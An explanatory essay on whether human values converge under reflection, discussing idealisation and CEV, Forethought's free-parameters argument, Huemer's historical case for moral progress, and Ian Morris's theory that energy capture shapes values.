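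If facts do not single out a procedure, people's own preferences might. Yudkowsky's clause about being the people we wished we were relies partly on such preferences. But someone can be just as torn about how to reflect as about what to value, and can also prefer a bad method, such as one that makes their present beliefs permanent before they have learned much. Carlsmith argues that it is circular to dismiss such a preference on the grounds that the person would not choose that method if they were better informed, because this uses an idealised person to decide how to idealise people.

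A bad procedure for changing people's values can still pass the test of whether they would approve of it afterwards. Someone brainwashed into wanting nothing but paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing. This is a problem for CEV, which allows humanity to replace the extrapolation procedure if its extrapolated wishes favour another one. That protects people from a procedure that would lead them to reject it, but not from one that would give them bad values and lead them to approve of it.

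Carlsmith still sees some use in idealisation. Many procedures may give much the same answer, or at least answers that have a lot in common. Few plausible versions of him, for example, would want to maximise the amount of helium in the universe or eat as many bricks as possible. But he doubts that there is always a fact for him to discover about which idealised self is the real authority, so at some point he may have to choose which of them to trust.

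### Two utilitarians

A Forethought essay argues that, without moral realism, there is little reason to expect reflection to lead different people to the same answers on every question that logic and facts leave open. It calls these questions "free parameters". Even two people who have converged on classical utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, would need to decide what happiness is, which brains or other physical systems produce it most efficiently, and which experiences contain the most of it.

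Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, have enough resources to create either 100 million lives of deep calm or 50 million lives of exhilaration, and both know exactly what each life would be like. Ana thinks the two kinds of life are equally happy, so she counts 100 million units of happiness in the first future and 50 million in the second. Ben thinks an exhilarated life contains four times as much happiness as a calm one, so he counts 100 million and 200 million. Each therefore thinks the other's preferred future has only half the value of their own.

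Ana and Ben had only two kinds of experience to choose from. Forethought expects advanced technology to make a vast range of experiences possible, including many that nobody has ever had. Reflection would have to lead Ana and Ben to the same point in this range, which the essay compares to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. People who are not utilitarians must also settle questions such as how to trade happiness against knowledge or beauty, and whether each extra unit of a good thing adds less value than the last.

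Ana or Ben may simply be wrong about how good exhilaration is. If goodness is a real feature of experiences, and having a good experience tends to make people recognise it as good, then they could try both experiences and compare them. Forethought takes this possibility seriously, but in its argument about free parameters it assumes that moral realism is false and that experiences are not objectively good in this way. Even if they are, trying both might not settle the matter. Carlsmith imagines a machine that gives people such intense bliss that they come out thinking time in the machine is the highest good. Their new view could come from having learned how good bliss is or from addiction.

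Present agreement can hide differences like Ana and Ben's. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but Forethought points out that these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure can support a new hospital, and so can someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want. As their power grows, they will have less reason to want the same things. The first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second could regard as a very poor life.

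How damaging the argument from free parameters is depends on how much agreement is needed. Forethought asks whether people would agree on a future that achieves most of the value they think possible. If the best futures are rare and specific, even a small difference in values can lose much of that value. CEV requires less agreement. Ana still counts 50 million units of happiness in Ben's future, and would much prefer it to one in which a machine has turned everybody into paperclips. Ana and Ben would both want the machine stopped, and a CEV-guided AI could stop it while leaving the choice between calm and exhilaration open. The argument is therefore much stronger against a single detailed ideal than against a shared list of things to prevent.

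### Whether anything pulls people together

Forethought also argues that people agree as much as they do partly because they have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, but that is little reason to think they will be close after 100 miles. If they walk in straight lines whose directions differ by one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

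The essay treats reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which people keep changing direction. On this picture, more reflection means more disagreement. In the simplest version, two people start at the same point on a line and each repeatedly takes one step left or right at random. The typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps each has taken, from about 14 steps after 100 to about 141 after 10,000.

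But this result holds only if nothing draws the walkers together. Suppose that each time they step, they also move a tenth of the way toward the same fixed point. The typical distance between them then levels off at a little over three steps, however long they walk. Sound arguments could have this effect if the same arguments persuade everyone. The disagreement is therefore about whether there is such a pull and how strong it is.

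Moral truth could lead people to the same values if they can detect it. Shared human nature could too, and many people who hope for CEV without believing in moral realism seem to have something like this in mind. They expect humans to agree with one another on reflection, but not with aliens or AI systems built differently. Forethought thinks this is less plausible than it looks, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead people to the same detailed ideal. It considers two other outcomes more likely. Either almost nobody would converge, or something about the world itself, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, would lead many humans, aliens and AIs to the same values.

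Joel Leibo and colleagues argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that people can live together without sharing a deeper aim. In their view, societies contain a great deal of disagreement that no argument would remove, but stay together because they have ways of managing conflict, including laws and a shared sense of what is appropriate in different settings. They criticise the idea that a society has one deep objective, such as minimising suffering, that is perhaps hidden from its members. They also worry that searching for a common objective could end with one group imposing its values on the rest.

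This account describes how actual societies work, so it can't show what people would want after ideal reflection. Even a group that quarrels constantly might agree after such reflection. But the account does remove a reason to presume that people would agree. Two religious communities may keep the peace for centuries because each prefers toleration to war, and if their members thought longer and more clearly about God, they might find that they had even less in common than they had supposed.

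## The argument that history shows people discovering moral truth

If people can detect moral truth, their values might converge on it over the centuries, and history should show some sign of this. Huemer thinks it does. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* is the fullest attempt to use historical evidence to defend a truth-tracking account, on which people's moral beliefs move over time toward what is objectively right.

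Huemer's opponents offer debunking explanations of morality, which account for moral beliefs in a way that gives no reason to think them true. If a hypnotist had planted your moral beliefs on a whim, for example, they would be a poor guide to right and wrong, even if a few happened to be correct. The explanations philosophers propose appeal to emotion, culture or natural selection. Huemer agrees that these influences affect nearly everyone's moral beliefs, and accepts that only a small minority of such beliefs may amount to knowledge. But he doesn't think these influences can explain why so many societies have become more liberal.

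He uses "liberal" so broadly that it covers nearly every ethicist today, but he insists that its parts (equality, dignity and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence) belong together. He contrasts liberalism with "schliberalism", his made-up view that fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and breaking promises is fine. If the whole world became schliberal, we would probably look for a separate explanation for each of these three beliefs, whereas one explanation seems to be enough for a world that becomes liberal.

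### The decline of violence

Huemer cites estimates that between 10% and 30% of deaths in societies without states were killings, mostly of men in war. The estimates come from seven societies that anthropologists studied and sixteen archaeological sites where researchers examined human remains for signs of violence. He compares them with the much lower figures for Europe and the United States in the twentieth century.

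Researchers dispute how well samples like these represent prehistoric life. Sixteen sites are few for a period of about 200,000 years, and a mass grave is more likely to attract attention than a cemetery with no signs of violence. The estimates make it plausible that many early societies were very violent, but we can't infer from them how violent the typical one was.

For later periods Huemer relies on murder rates, reporting that Europe's fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Today's rate varies widely between countries. The *Global Study on Homicide* (UNODC, 2023) gives a European rate of 2.2 in 2021, but Russia's was 15 times as high as Czechia's. Italy's statistics office, Istat, gives an average of 0.91 for the European Union in 2023, with 0.57 in Italy, 1.30 in France and 2.62 in Lithuania. Most of the medieval evidence comes from western and northern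 Europe, so about 1 is a fairer modern comparison than 3. Recent changes are much smaller. Eurostat (2026) counts 3,953 intentional homicides in the EU in 2024, 11% fewer than in 2014 and 8% more than in 2021.

The medieval figure is much less certain. *Hard numbers* (Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues, 2021) examines the criminologist Manuel Eisner's database, which is the source for most graphs of the decline. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term*, updated in October 2026, still takes its historical estimates from Eisner. One well-known figure is a rate of 110 per 100,000 for Oxford in the 1340s. Oxford had about 6,000 people, so this means six or seven killings a year. The historian who calculated the rate had records for six years, but left out the two with the fewest killings because he assumed those records were incomplete.

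Population estimates are as much of a problem. When Schwerhoff and colleagues used a newer, much larger estimate for Hertfordshire, the county's homicide rate for the early seventeenth century fell from 17.4 to 3.6. Medicine also distorts the comparison, since many people who died of infected wounds in 1600 would survive today. Schwerhoff and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet proved a long-term decline in violence since the Middle Ages, though they accept that it fell in several places, including London, Amsterdam and Stockholm, during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

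Their criticism makes the size of the fall very uncertain, but I'd be wrong to read it as showing there was none.

The recalculated average for late medieval Nuremberg is 7.5, well below the 20 in Eisner's database but still about eight times the EU's rate today.

A lower murder rate is also only indirect evidence about values. Eisner reports in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* that the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr attributed the decline to "growing sensitization to violence" and to stronger internal and external controls on aggression. External controls, such as courts that reliably punish killers, could reduce murder without changing anyone's values. The conduct people admired is better evidence. Huemer points out that Alexander became "the Great" by conquering his neighbours, and that in 1804 the American vice president, Aaron Burr, killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel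 over some disparaging remarks. People today would not see such a killing as a defence of honour.

### Punishment, slavery and self-government

The rest of the evidence comes mostly from laws and institutions, which are easier to date. In medieval times, people could be executed for stealing cabbages, gossiping or talking back to their parents, and courts tortured suspected witches until they confessed and named others. Huemer writes that Europe and most of the world have abolished torture over the past four centuries. Country after country abolished slavery in the past two hundred years, until it was legal nowhere. Votes for women spread from around 1920. Huemer finds no democracies in 1800, and about as many countries became democratic in roughly the last twenty years of his data as in the previous two hundred. His data end in 2010, so his remark that democracy "appears poised to take over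 the globe" is an old forecast.

Huemer also counts the end of the British and French empires as moral progress. Genghis Khan would probably have executed someone like Gandhi at once, whereas Britain eventually gave up India. Huemer argues that the British had the power to keep their empire but gave it up because they had more of a conscience than earlier conquerors. This is harder to accept than his claims about slavery, because Britain in 1947 was deeply in debt after a world war, so the cost of staying may have mattered as well as conscience.

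### Why genes and chance are poor explanations

Huemer argues that natural selection cannot explain this record, whether or not liberal values help people have surviving children. If they have always helped, they should have spread long before recorded history, which covers only a few thousand years. If they have never helped, natural selection might explain why people used to be illiberal, but not why they stopped. Huemer would welcome that explanation of illiberal values, since it would debunk the values he rejects without debunking his own.

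Huemer argues that genes change too slowly to explain the spread of liberal values, even though those values may have begun to help people survive and reproduce only recently, as societies changed. American states enforced racial segregation until the 1960s, and within fifty years, proposing to bring it back would have ended a politician's career. That is too fast for the change to have come from racists having fewer children.

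A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that one gene makes people liberal, that each child simply inherits a parent's version, and that carriers have 10% more surviving children than everyone else. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a tenth each generation. Carriers would need about 46 generations, or more than 1,100 years, to go from 10% of the population to 90%. To do it in one generation, they would need 81 times as many children as everyone else. (A gene could instead make people liberal whenever they became rich and safe, which would require no genetic change, but Huemer sees no reason to believe in one.)

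Culture can change much faster than genes, but Huemer thinks that "our culture changed" only restates what needs explaining. He also thinks the change was too orderly to be random. It went on for centuries, affected nearly every country and made attitudes more liberal on war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. If attitudes on each subject had been equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, the chance of all nine becoming more liberal would be 1 in 512.

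That figure exaggerates the strength of the case, because Huemer chose the subjects knowing how they had turned out. The subjects are also not independent, since someone who comes to see other people as equals will probably change their mind about several at once. The pattern does support a common cause. Candidates include moral truth and growing wealth. Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the data fit antirealism better.

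Another of Huemer's reasons for preferring moral truth is that liberal beliefs tend to oppose the biases we would expect from genes and culture. Natural selection could easily have made men furious about unfaithful wives, because a deceived husband might raise another man's child. Traditional religious law punished adultery with death, but modern law treats it as grounds for divorce. Groups that taught their members to despise outsiders may also have outlasted others, yet many people now reject that attitude.

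This is some evidence that natural selection did not produce liberal beliefs directly. It is weaker evidence that those beliefs are true, because people can resist a bias and still be wrong. A vow of lifelong celibacy, for example, goes strongly against natural selection, but few people would conclude from this that sex is wrong.

### The comparison with science

Antirealists often argue that if there were moral facts, cultures would not disagree so much about morality. Huemer answers that cultures have disagreed just as much about nature. In one ancient Egyptian account, Sky and Moisture mated and produced the Earth, while the Iroquois told of a muskrat that piled mud on a turtle's back to make the continents. Astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela now agree about how the Earth formed. If people can also discover moral facts, we should expect early disagreement, increasingly subtle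 theories and slow convergence in ethics, and Huemer believes we find all of these.

The convergence is doubtful, since recent surveys show values in different countries moving apart. Moral agreement also comes about differently from agreement in science or mathematics. Geologists can date rocks by measuring radioactive decay, and would have good reason to trust the result even if most people rejected it. Huemer's closer comparison is with mathematics, because he thinks moral knowledge is a priori, meaning it does not ultimately rest on observation. But mathematicians can usually check a proof line by line and agree on whether it works, while people who disagree about capital punishment have no comparable procedure.

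The comparison does help Huemer with a different objection. Most people today believe slavery is wrong because their culture taught them so, and in the American South two hundred years ago they would probably have learned the opposite. A sceptic concludes that they don't *know* slavery is wrong, even if it is. Huemer points out that most people also learn the age of the Earth from their culture, and an ancient Egyptian who trusted the local experts would have got it wrong. We still know that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, because the experts we trust used a reliable method. A belief that slavery is wrong can be knowledge too, if the culture that passed it on had a reliable way of reaching it.

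### How reformers could move a society toward the truth

Huemer assumes that people have a general ability to gain a priori knowledge, which they use in mathematics and can also use, less reliably, in ethics. Emotions, desires and upbringing interfere with this ability, so early societies start with very mistaken moral beliefs, just as they start with mistaken beliefs about nature.

Some people are less biased than their neighbours, or better at moral judgment, so they notice an error that others miss. They rarely see the whole truth, because it is much easier to accept an idea that differs a little from what everyone around you believes than one that differs a lot. A medieval European might have concluded that execution was too harsh for minor crimes, but hardly anyone at the time could have taken seriously the idea that the state should never execute people, even if it is true.

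John Locke is Huemer's main example. In his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), Locke argued against persecuting people for their religion, but he refused to tolerate atheists because he thought someone who did not fear God had no reason to keep an oath. Once people had accepted toleration among believers, later reformers could extend it to atheists.

Huemer gives two reasons why reformers tend to win. They are more rational than their opponents on average, so they do better in argument. They are also more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders, because the intelligence and reflectiveness that help people recognize a prejudice also help them get influential jobs. The next generation starts from these improved values, and some of its members make a little more progress.

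The process can change a society's views greatly without any moral geniuses. Suppose the correct view of some question is at 90 on a scale and a society starts at 10. If each generation moves a tenth of the remaining distance, the society will reach about 62 after ten generations and about 80 after twenty. But the arithmetic would be the same if the view at 90 were wrong. If influential people were drawn toward values that suited them, society would approach those values just as steadily.

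Huemer therefore has to show that the people who persuade their societies tend to be right. His own examples make this harder, because the writers he quotes to show how people used to glorify war, Friedrich Nietzsche, Henry Adams and Émile Zola, were all gifted and influential. Many prominent scientists and social reformers also supported eugenics in the early twentieth century. A few bad reformers do not refute Huemer, since he needs only a tendency, but counting how often reformers were right requires a view of what was right.

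Some reformers also saw the injustice because they suffered from it. Forethought attributes much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty to protests, strikes and movements by the groups that were harmed. An enslaved person did not need unusual moral insight to object to slavery. People may still discover moral truth this way, if victims are well placed to notice wrongs that others overlook. The progress could also reflect a change in who had the power to make others listen.

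### How injustice could explain abolition

Moral facts are unlikely causes of anything. Huemer accepts this, and says he does not mean that injustice seeped out of slavery and started pushing matter around. In his view, we can explain an event by showing that it was to be expected, given certain facts and some general regularities. Someone who tries to arrange 13 chairs in several equal rows, with more than one chair in each, will fail because 13 is a prime number. Its being prime does not push the chairs. Huemer's explanation of abolition runs as follows:

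1. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that are widely regarded as seriously unjust.
5. So people would probably abolish slavery.

The first step requires that people have some ability to detect moral facts, which may seem mysterious if those facts cause nothing. Huemer replies that numbers cause nothing either, and people know a great deal about them. This is a fair reply to someone who accepts a priori knowledge in mathematics but thinks ethics has a special problem. He does not try to convince anyone who rejects a priori knowledge altogether.

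A more serious difficulty is that we cannot confirm the first step by looking at history unless we already know which moral beliefs were accurate. Huemer answers that we should accept the first two steps together because they explain so much, as scientists accept particles they cannot see. But the fourth step requires only that people believed slavery was unjust. If something other than slavery's injustice can explain why that belief spread, the explanation of abolition works just as well without assuming that slavery was unjust.

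### Judging the past by the values it gave us

Forethought's warning that people tend to approve of whatever values history gave them also applies to Huemer's argument. The essay suggests that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. In setting out the sceptic's case, Huemer himself says that it seems illegitimate to use the moral beliefs your culture gave you as evidence that your culture is good at finding moral truth.

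In *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex, a character called Berenice points out that Europeans did little colonising before about 1450 and a great deal over the next five hundred years. She asks whether Huemer would have declared colonialism an objective moral truth if he had been writing in 1750.

Huemer could answer that Europeans admired conquest long before 1450, and that colonialism spread because they became able to cross oceans. That would make colonialism a change in practice more than in values. But he also treats the end of the empires as evidence that values changed, so he would need some way to tell when a change in practice reflects a change in values.

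The objection does not defeat Huemer's whole argument. Values moved toward present ones fairly steadily, over centuries and on many subjects. Any history of values ends with present values, but random drift would have taken a much less direct route. The steady movement therefore still needs an explanation, even if our approval of liberal values is no reason to prefer Huemer's.

### Changes in the other direction

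Huemer struggles to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. Forethought lists several ways the world may have become morally worse, and adds that people easily overlook them because pointing them out often means defending an unpopular view. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. The number of people in prison has also risen enormously.

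Mass incarceration is the more direct challenge to Huemer, because his definition of liberalism includes opposition to coercion. He might reply that prison often replaced hanging or mutilation, or that he is concerned only with *gratuitous* coercion. But supporters of long sentences do not consider them gratuitous, and the medieval judges who ordered hangings presumably thought the same of hanging.

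Factory farming is consistent with a trend toward treating persons as equals, because most people do not regard chickens as persons. It may not reflect a change in values either, since people may have cared just as little about chickens before they could buy them cheaply. But if animal suffering matters a great deal, a society can become steadily more liberal while doing more harm than ever.

Whether a change counts as regress depends on the moral view one starts from. Forethought notes that a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might regret that families have become smaller. If American women had kept having an average of at least four children, the country would now have over a billion people, many of them presumably glad to be alive. Most people would not call smaller families a moral failure.

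Forethought points out that animals cannot organise or go on strike, so their treatment offers a way to test Huemer's mechanism. If societies give up factory farming at a real sacrifice to themselves, because a few people saw that it was wrong and persuaded the rest, they will have changed in the way he describes. His reformers will have played a much smaller part if societies give it up only once something cheaper replaces it.

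## How energy capture is said to shape values

Morris attributes changes in values to how people get their energy, whereas Huemer thinks reformers changed their societies by seeing that a practice was wrong and persuading other people. On Morris's account, people try many ways of living and gradually come to believe that the ones that make them richer and stronger than their neighbours are right. He presented the theory in the Tanner Lectures at Princeton in October 2012, then expanded it into a book. He covers only values about political, economic and gender inequality, and violence. He suspects that most other values would show the same pattern, and says that critics could try to prove him wrong by checking.

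### From energy to values

Danaher's summary of the book for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, presents the theory as a chain of causes, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People adopt a new way of capturing energy, such as growing wheat instead of gathering wild plants.
2. The new method can support more people, so populations become larger and denser.
3. Larger populations need different kinds of organisation, and people experiment with them.
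4. The experiments encourage different values. Societies whose values suit their organisation do better than the rest.
5. Most societies that get their energy in the same way therefore end up with similar values.

Something outside the chain has to start it. According to *The Evolution of Value Systems* (Bisin 2017), an economist's review of Morris's book, Morris attributes the start of farming to the warmer climate after a cold, dry period ended in about 9600 BCE. He attributes the start of industry largely to geography, because wages in north-western Europe rose once large ships made the Atlantic a trade route.

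The fourth step is the most important, and it happens partly through individual choices. In *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris 2022), the 80,000 Hours interview, Morris imagines someone insulting him. A seventeenth-century English nobleman who failed to draw his rapier would lose the respect of everyone he knew, but a Stanford professor who stabbed a rude student would ruin his life. The professor doesn't need a moral theory to see that a witty reply is the better choice.

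Societies also copy or replace one another. When farmers spread into foragers' territory, the foragers could move away, fight, or take up farming. But farmers had many more children, and Morris says people in the British Isles now get only 10% to 20% of their DNA from the populations who lived there before farming. Insofar as farmers replaced foragers, foraging values could disappear without anyone changing their mind.

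Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Morris, doubted that competition is still so strong. If Australia stopped women from working, it would become poorer, but probably nobody would invade. Morris disagreed, because countries also compete without fighting. He accepted Wiblin's suggestion that people tend to give up values once they see how much they lose by holding them. The modern part of the theory therefore depends on what people want, since a country that preferred its traditions to the extra money would have less reason to change.

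Morris thinks biological evolution limits what people can come to value. In passages from the book collected online as *Farmers, Foragers, Fossils* (Morris 2021), he argues that it gave people everywhere a few core concerns, including fairness, love, preventing harm and treating some things as sacred. He says energy capture affects how people interpret these concerns. Foragers think fairness means treating everyone the same, whereas farmers think it means treating different people differently, because they see a peasant and a pharaoh as obviously unalike.

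### How much energy each stage captures

Morris counts fuel and other sources of energy as well as food. People need about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day to stay alive, and cooking roughly doubles their energy use. Danaher reports that the most successful foraging societies captured about 5,000 kilocalories per person per day, and the most successful farming societies about 30,000. By the 1970s, industrial societies in the West averaged over 230,000.

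These estimates come from Morris's earlier work on an index of social development. The index combines energy capture with social organisation, war-making capacity and information technology, as he explained in his talk *The Measure of Civilization* (Morris 2013). He takes the recent figures from government statistics. For earlier periods, he combines archaeological and written evidence with other scholars' estimates, starting from a set that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971. Cook estimated 5,000 kilocalories for hunters, 12,000 for early farmers, 26,000 for advanced farmers, 77,000 for nineteenth-century industrial societies, and 230,000 for the United States in 1970.

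The modern figure depends on which countries one includes. A LessWrong review of Morris's book puts rich countries at around 120,000, give or take a factor of two. That is still about four times the highest farming figure, so the three stages remain far apart.

The theory requires more precise estimates of energy capture within the farming stage. Morris argues that male dominance and forced labour were "functionally necessary" to farming societies that captured more than 10,000 kilocalories per person per day. Around that level, towns grew past 10,000 people and a few people took control of government. Nobody measured ancient energy use directly, so it is hard to be confident that a particular society captured 11,000 kilocalories per person per day rather than 9,000.

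The table simplifies the values that Morris finds at each stage. He describes his own version as "reductionist, simplifying and doubtless distorting".

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy captured, in kilocalories per person per day | About 5,000 | Up to about 30,000 | Over 230,000 in the West by the 1970s |
| Political inequality | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Economic inequality | Bad | Good | Acceptable within limits |
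| Gender inequality | Acceptable within limits | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Acceptable in some disputes | Mostly bad, except when rulers use it | Bad |

Farming societies accept more inequality than foraging or industrial ones. Foragers have little chance to become rich, because they move often and cannot fence off wild animals or plants scattered over a huge area. A hunter who kills a large animal can't store the meat, so he shares it and hopes that others will return the favour. Farmers can store grain and own land, so some of them can become rich. Industrial societies tolerate some economic inequality because it gives people a reason to work and invest, but they use taxes to limit it.

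Economic inequality itself follows a similar pattern. Its usual measure, the Gini coefficient, runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Danaher gives averages of 0.25 for foragers and 0.48 for farmers, and reports Morris's view that fossil-fuel societies do best with a coefficient between 0.25 and 0.35.

Violence does not follow this pattern. The LessWrong review very roughly estimates that 10% of people in forager societies died violently, compared with 5% in farming societies and 0.7% today. Morris credits governments with most of the decline, because rulers who wanted taxes had good reason to stop their subjects killing one another. People then became less tolerant of violence because they no longer gained from it.

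### Gender as a worked example

Men dominate most forager bands, but not by much. A mistreated wife can often leave her husband easily, and people tend to be relaxed about premarital sex. Morris explains this partly by how little foragers have to pass on. Children learn where to find game and ripe plants, but everyone in the group can use these, so it matters less to a man whether he is the father of his wife's children.

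Farming changes each step of this chain. Families get their energy from particular fields, which they have to clear, water and defend. Staying in one place makes it easier to raise several small children at once, and average births per woman rise from a little over four to nearly seven. Most women therefore spend their adult lives pregnant or looking after young children.

The larger population also requires different work. Ploughing and irrigation favour people with strong upper bodies. Grain needs threshing, grinding and baking, and a permanent house needs upkeep. A woman can do much of the indoor work while minding children. Skeletons from Syria suggest that by 7000 BCE both men and women regularly carried heavy loads, but only women had a kind of arthritis that probably came from kneeling to grind grain.

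Finally, values adapt to these conditions. Survival now depends on inheriting land, so men want to be sure that their heirs are their own children. Peasant men tended to marry at about 30, after inheriting, and women at about 15. Families guarded their daughters' virginity and punished unfaithful wives. Morris argues that societies organised this way were more efficient and replaced the others, and that both women and men came to see male authority as just. The villager riding the donkey at Assiros grew up with values like these.

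Fossil fuels removed much of the reason for this arrangement. Machines made muscle less important, household appliances saved time, and contraception let people have fewer children. Employers could also choose from twice as many workers if women took paid jobs. In the polls Morris cites, 81% of people say that gender equality is important. The figure is 98% in Britain, 78% in Iran and 60% in India.

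Differences among farmers support part of this explanation. In parts of Africa where land was plentiful and people were scarce, farmers dug the soil with hoes instead of ploughing it. Upper-body strength mattered less, and women did nearly as much of the field work as men. This is good evidence that the type of work affects gender roles, but weaker evidence that energy itself does, because the two kinds of farming differ in the labour they require as well as the amount of food they produce.

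The step about inheritance also has a gap, because a farm could pass to an adopted child. The LessWrong reviewer suggests that men may have evolved to care about biological fatherhood, which would limit the values a farming society could adopt.

### The Old Deal

Large farming societies needed roads, harbours, irrigation and armies, and Morris thinks that command from the top was the most effective way to provide them. The belief that justified this, which he calls the "Old Deal", was that some people have a duty to command and others to obey, and that things go well as long as everyone does their part.

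Kings called themselves shepherds of their people and claimed a special connection with the gods. Morris points out that the reasoning was circular, because it explained rulers' wealth by the gods' love and then used that wealth as proof that the gods loved them.

The Old Deal also justified slavery and serfdom. Families with enough land to live on preferred farming it to working for wages, so even a king might struggle to hire enough people for a large project. Threatening people was often cheaper than paying them. Morris finds slavery or serfdom in nearly every farming society and notes that in classical Athens as many as one person in three was a slave.

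Even rebels usually accepted the Old Deal. Russians had a saying that the tsar was good but the nobles were bad, and most people who rose against a king said he had broken the deal and they wanted a better king. But in the 1640s, some Chinese peasants called themselves "Levelling Kings" and asked what right their masters had to treat them as serfs. According to Morris, such challenges came only when farming societies were capturing nearly as much energy as they could.

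Socrates, Confucius and Jesus all criticised rulers, but the great empires turned their followers into supporters of the state. China's Han dynasty rewarded Confucians who emphasised duty and submission, and Rome did much the same with Stoicism and then Christianity. In the fourteenth century, one pope tried to stop Christians from saying that Jesus had been poor. People had criticisms of hierarchy for some two thousand years before they dismantled much of it, which is a problem for anyone who thinks good arguments are enough to change a society.

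### How strict the limits are

Morris describes the limits more strictly in his book than in the 2022 interview. In the first chapter, he writes that each form of social organisation is "dictated" by a way of capturing energy. In the interview, he denies that energy determines what kind of society people have. He says it sets the benefits and harms of their choices, and that people who choose badly suffer badly for it. This milder version is easier to believe but harder to test, because almost any society could count as one that has not yet suffered the consequences.

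Morris illustrates the limits with extreme cases. *Each age gets the inequality it needs* (Morris 2016), a set of slides for a lecture at the London School of Economics, places Louis XIV among foragers under the heading "A bad combination". A king with a court like his could not survive in the Kalahari Desert. Morris allows a great deal of variety within these limits. Ancient Greece had more than a thousand city-states, and Athens and Sparta had very different politics, economies and relations between men and women, but both were clearly different from a band of foragers.

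Morris argues that farming societies favour political hierarchy, so democratic Athens looks like an exception. Part of the answer is that Athenian democracy excluded women and slaves. Morris also classes Athens with Venice as a commercial city-state, a kind of farming society that obtained extra energy through trade. On this view, trading cities developed some modern values early because they captured more energy than their neighbours.

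*Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli 2016) objects that Morris doesn't explain how the extra energy made people more egalitarian. Venice's trade in spices, for instance, is an odd source of belief in equality. Ranalli suggests that trade itself is a better explanation, because merchants benefit from reliable laws, new ideas and the chance to rise in society, however much energy their city captures. The LessWrong reviewer similarly thinks that readers should often replace "energy" in Morris's argument with the institutions that make high energy use possible.

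Some foragers on the Pacific coast of North America are exceptions in the opposite direction. Wild food was so plentiful there that they became much less equal than most foragers. This fits the theory well, because they could accumulate wealth without farming. It fits Ranalli's version too, because abundance also allowed them to organise themselves differently.

Fossil-fuel societies are a harder case because the Soviet Union and the United States both ran on coal and oil, but one concentrated power at the top and the other held competitive elections. Morris treats them as rival experiments in how to run a high-energy society, and thinks the twentieth century showed that the liberal kind lasts longer. He may be right, but a few decades of competition between a handful of great powers is weak evidence about what kind of society fossil fuels require.

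### What ordinary farmers believed

Morris's book includes responses from four critics. One of them, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, distinguishes the values a society holds from those it ought to hold. Another, the historian of China Jonathan Spence, titled his response "But What Was It Really Like?", with a subtitle about the limitations of measuring historical values.

The evidence about farmers has serious limitations. Morris accepts that small, educated and mostly male elites wrote nearly all the surviving texts, and that these reveal little about the three-quarters or more of the population who did the farming. Even in classical Athens, only about one person in ten could read. Evidence about foragers is no better, because ancient foragers left no writing and modern ones have had contact with farmers and industrial societies.

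To fill the gap, Morris relies on archaeology and on anthropologists who studied peasants in the twentieth century. The anthropologists regularly found that peasants considered respect for authority part of being a good person. These reports are valuable because they do not come from ancient elites. But the peasants were subject to landlords and governments, and some may have had good reason not to tell a stranger what they thought of them.

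In the interview, Morris defended working with poor evidence more generally. No one can master every period, so he relies on specialists and accepts that any conclusion may need revision. Some researchers assume that errors from many different places will cancel out, unless something distorts all the evidence in the same way. Morris called this a "rather wild assumption", though perhaps a justified one. The assumption doesn't help much with the values of farmers, because members of the class that benefited from hierarchy wrote most of the texts, and more texts by such people would not correct the bias.

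The classicist Richard Seaford objected that Morris leaves out the role of values in class struggle. According to Bisin, Seaford complained that a theory that treats values as adaptations to the existing economy cannot explain how values help people overturn it. He also hinted that Morris's theory serves to justify the present economic order. On this view, the Old Deal may have been a story that rulers told because it suited them, rather than something society as a whole needed.

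Morris answers that farming societies were too alike for this to be the whole explanation. He would expect at least some of them to have had a different system if male authority had been inefficient, or if either men or women had not accepted it as just. But rulers in all these societies had soldiers and controlled land, so similar coercion could have produced similar results. The LessWrong reviewer suggests as a compromise that societies did better if they persuaded their members to sincerely accept hierarchy, in which case efficiency and indoctrination would both be part of the explanation.

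Ranalli doubts that farming societies had a single set of values. Warriors from herding peoples often conquered farmers and ruled them, in places including Egypt, Mesopotamia, China, India and Persia. These rulers valued rank and violence more than the farmers did. Morris leaves herders out of his three stages, as the novelist Margaret Atwood also pointed out in her response.

Ranalli also rejects the claim that farming societies needed slaves, pointing out that some had none. If extra workers on a farm produced very little, as Morris suggests, a landowner should have wanted fewer. Morris could reply that he means forced labour of every kind, and that threats made even unproductive workers worth having. But that explains why forced labour suited landowners, not why the society as a whole needed it.

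### Different values at the same level of energy

Morris also tests his theory on modern countries. He compares the share of each country's economy outside farming with its people's answers to the World Values Survey, using a scale from traditional to secular views of religion, family and authority. Less agricultural countries tend to be more secular. However, Bisin reports that the relationship accounts for only 24% of the variation between countries.

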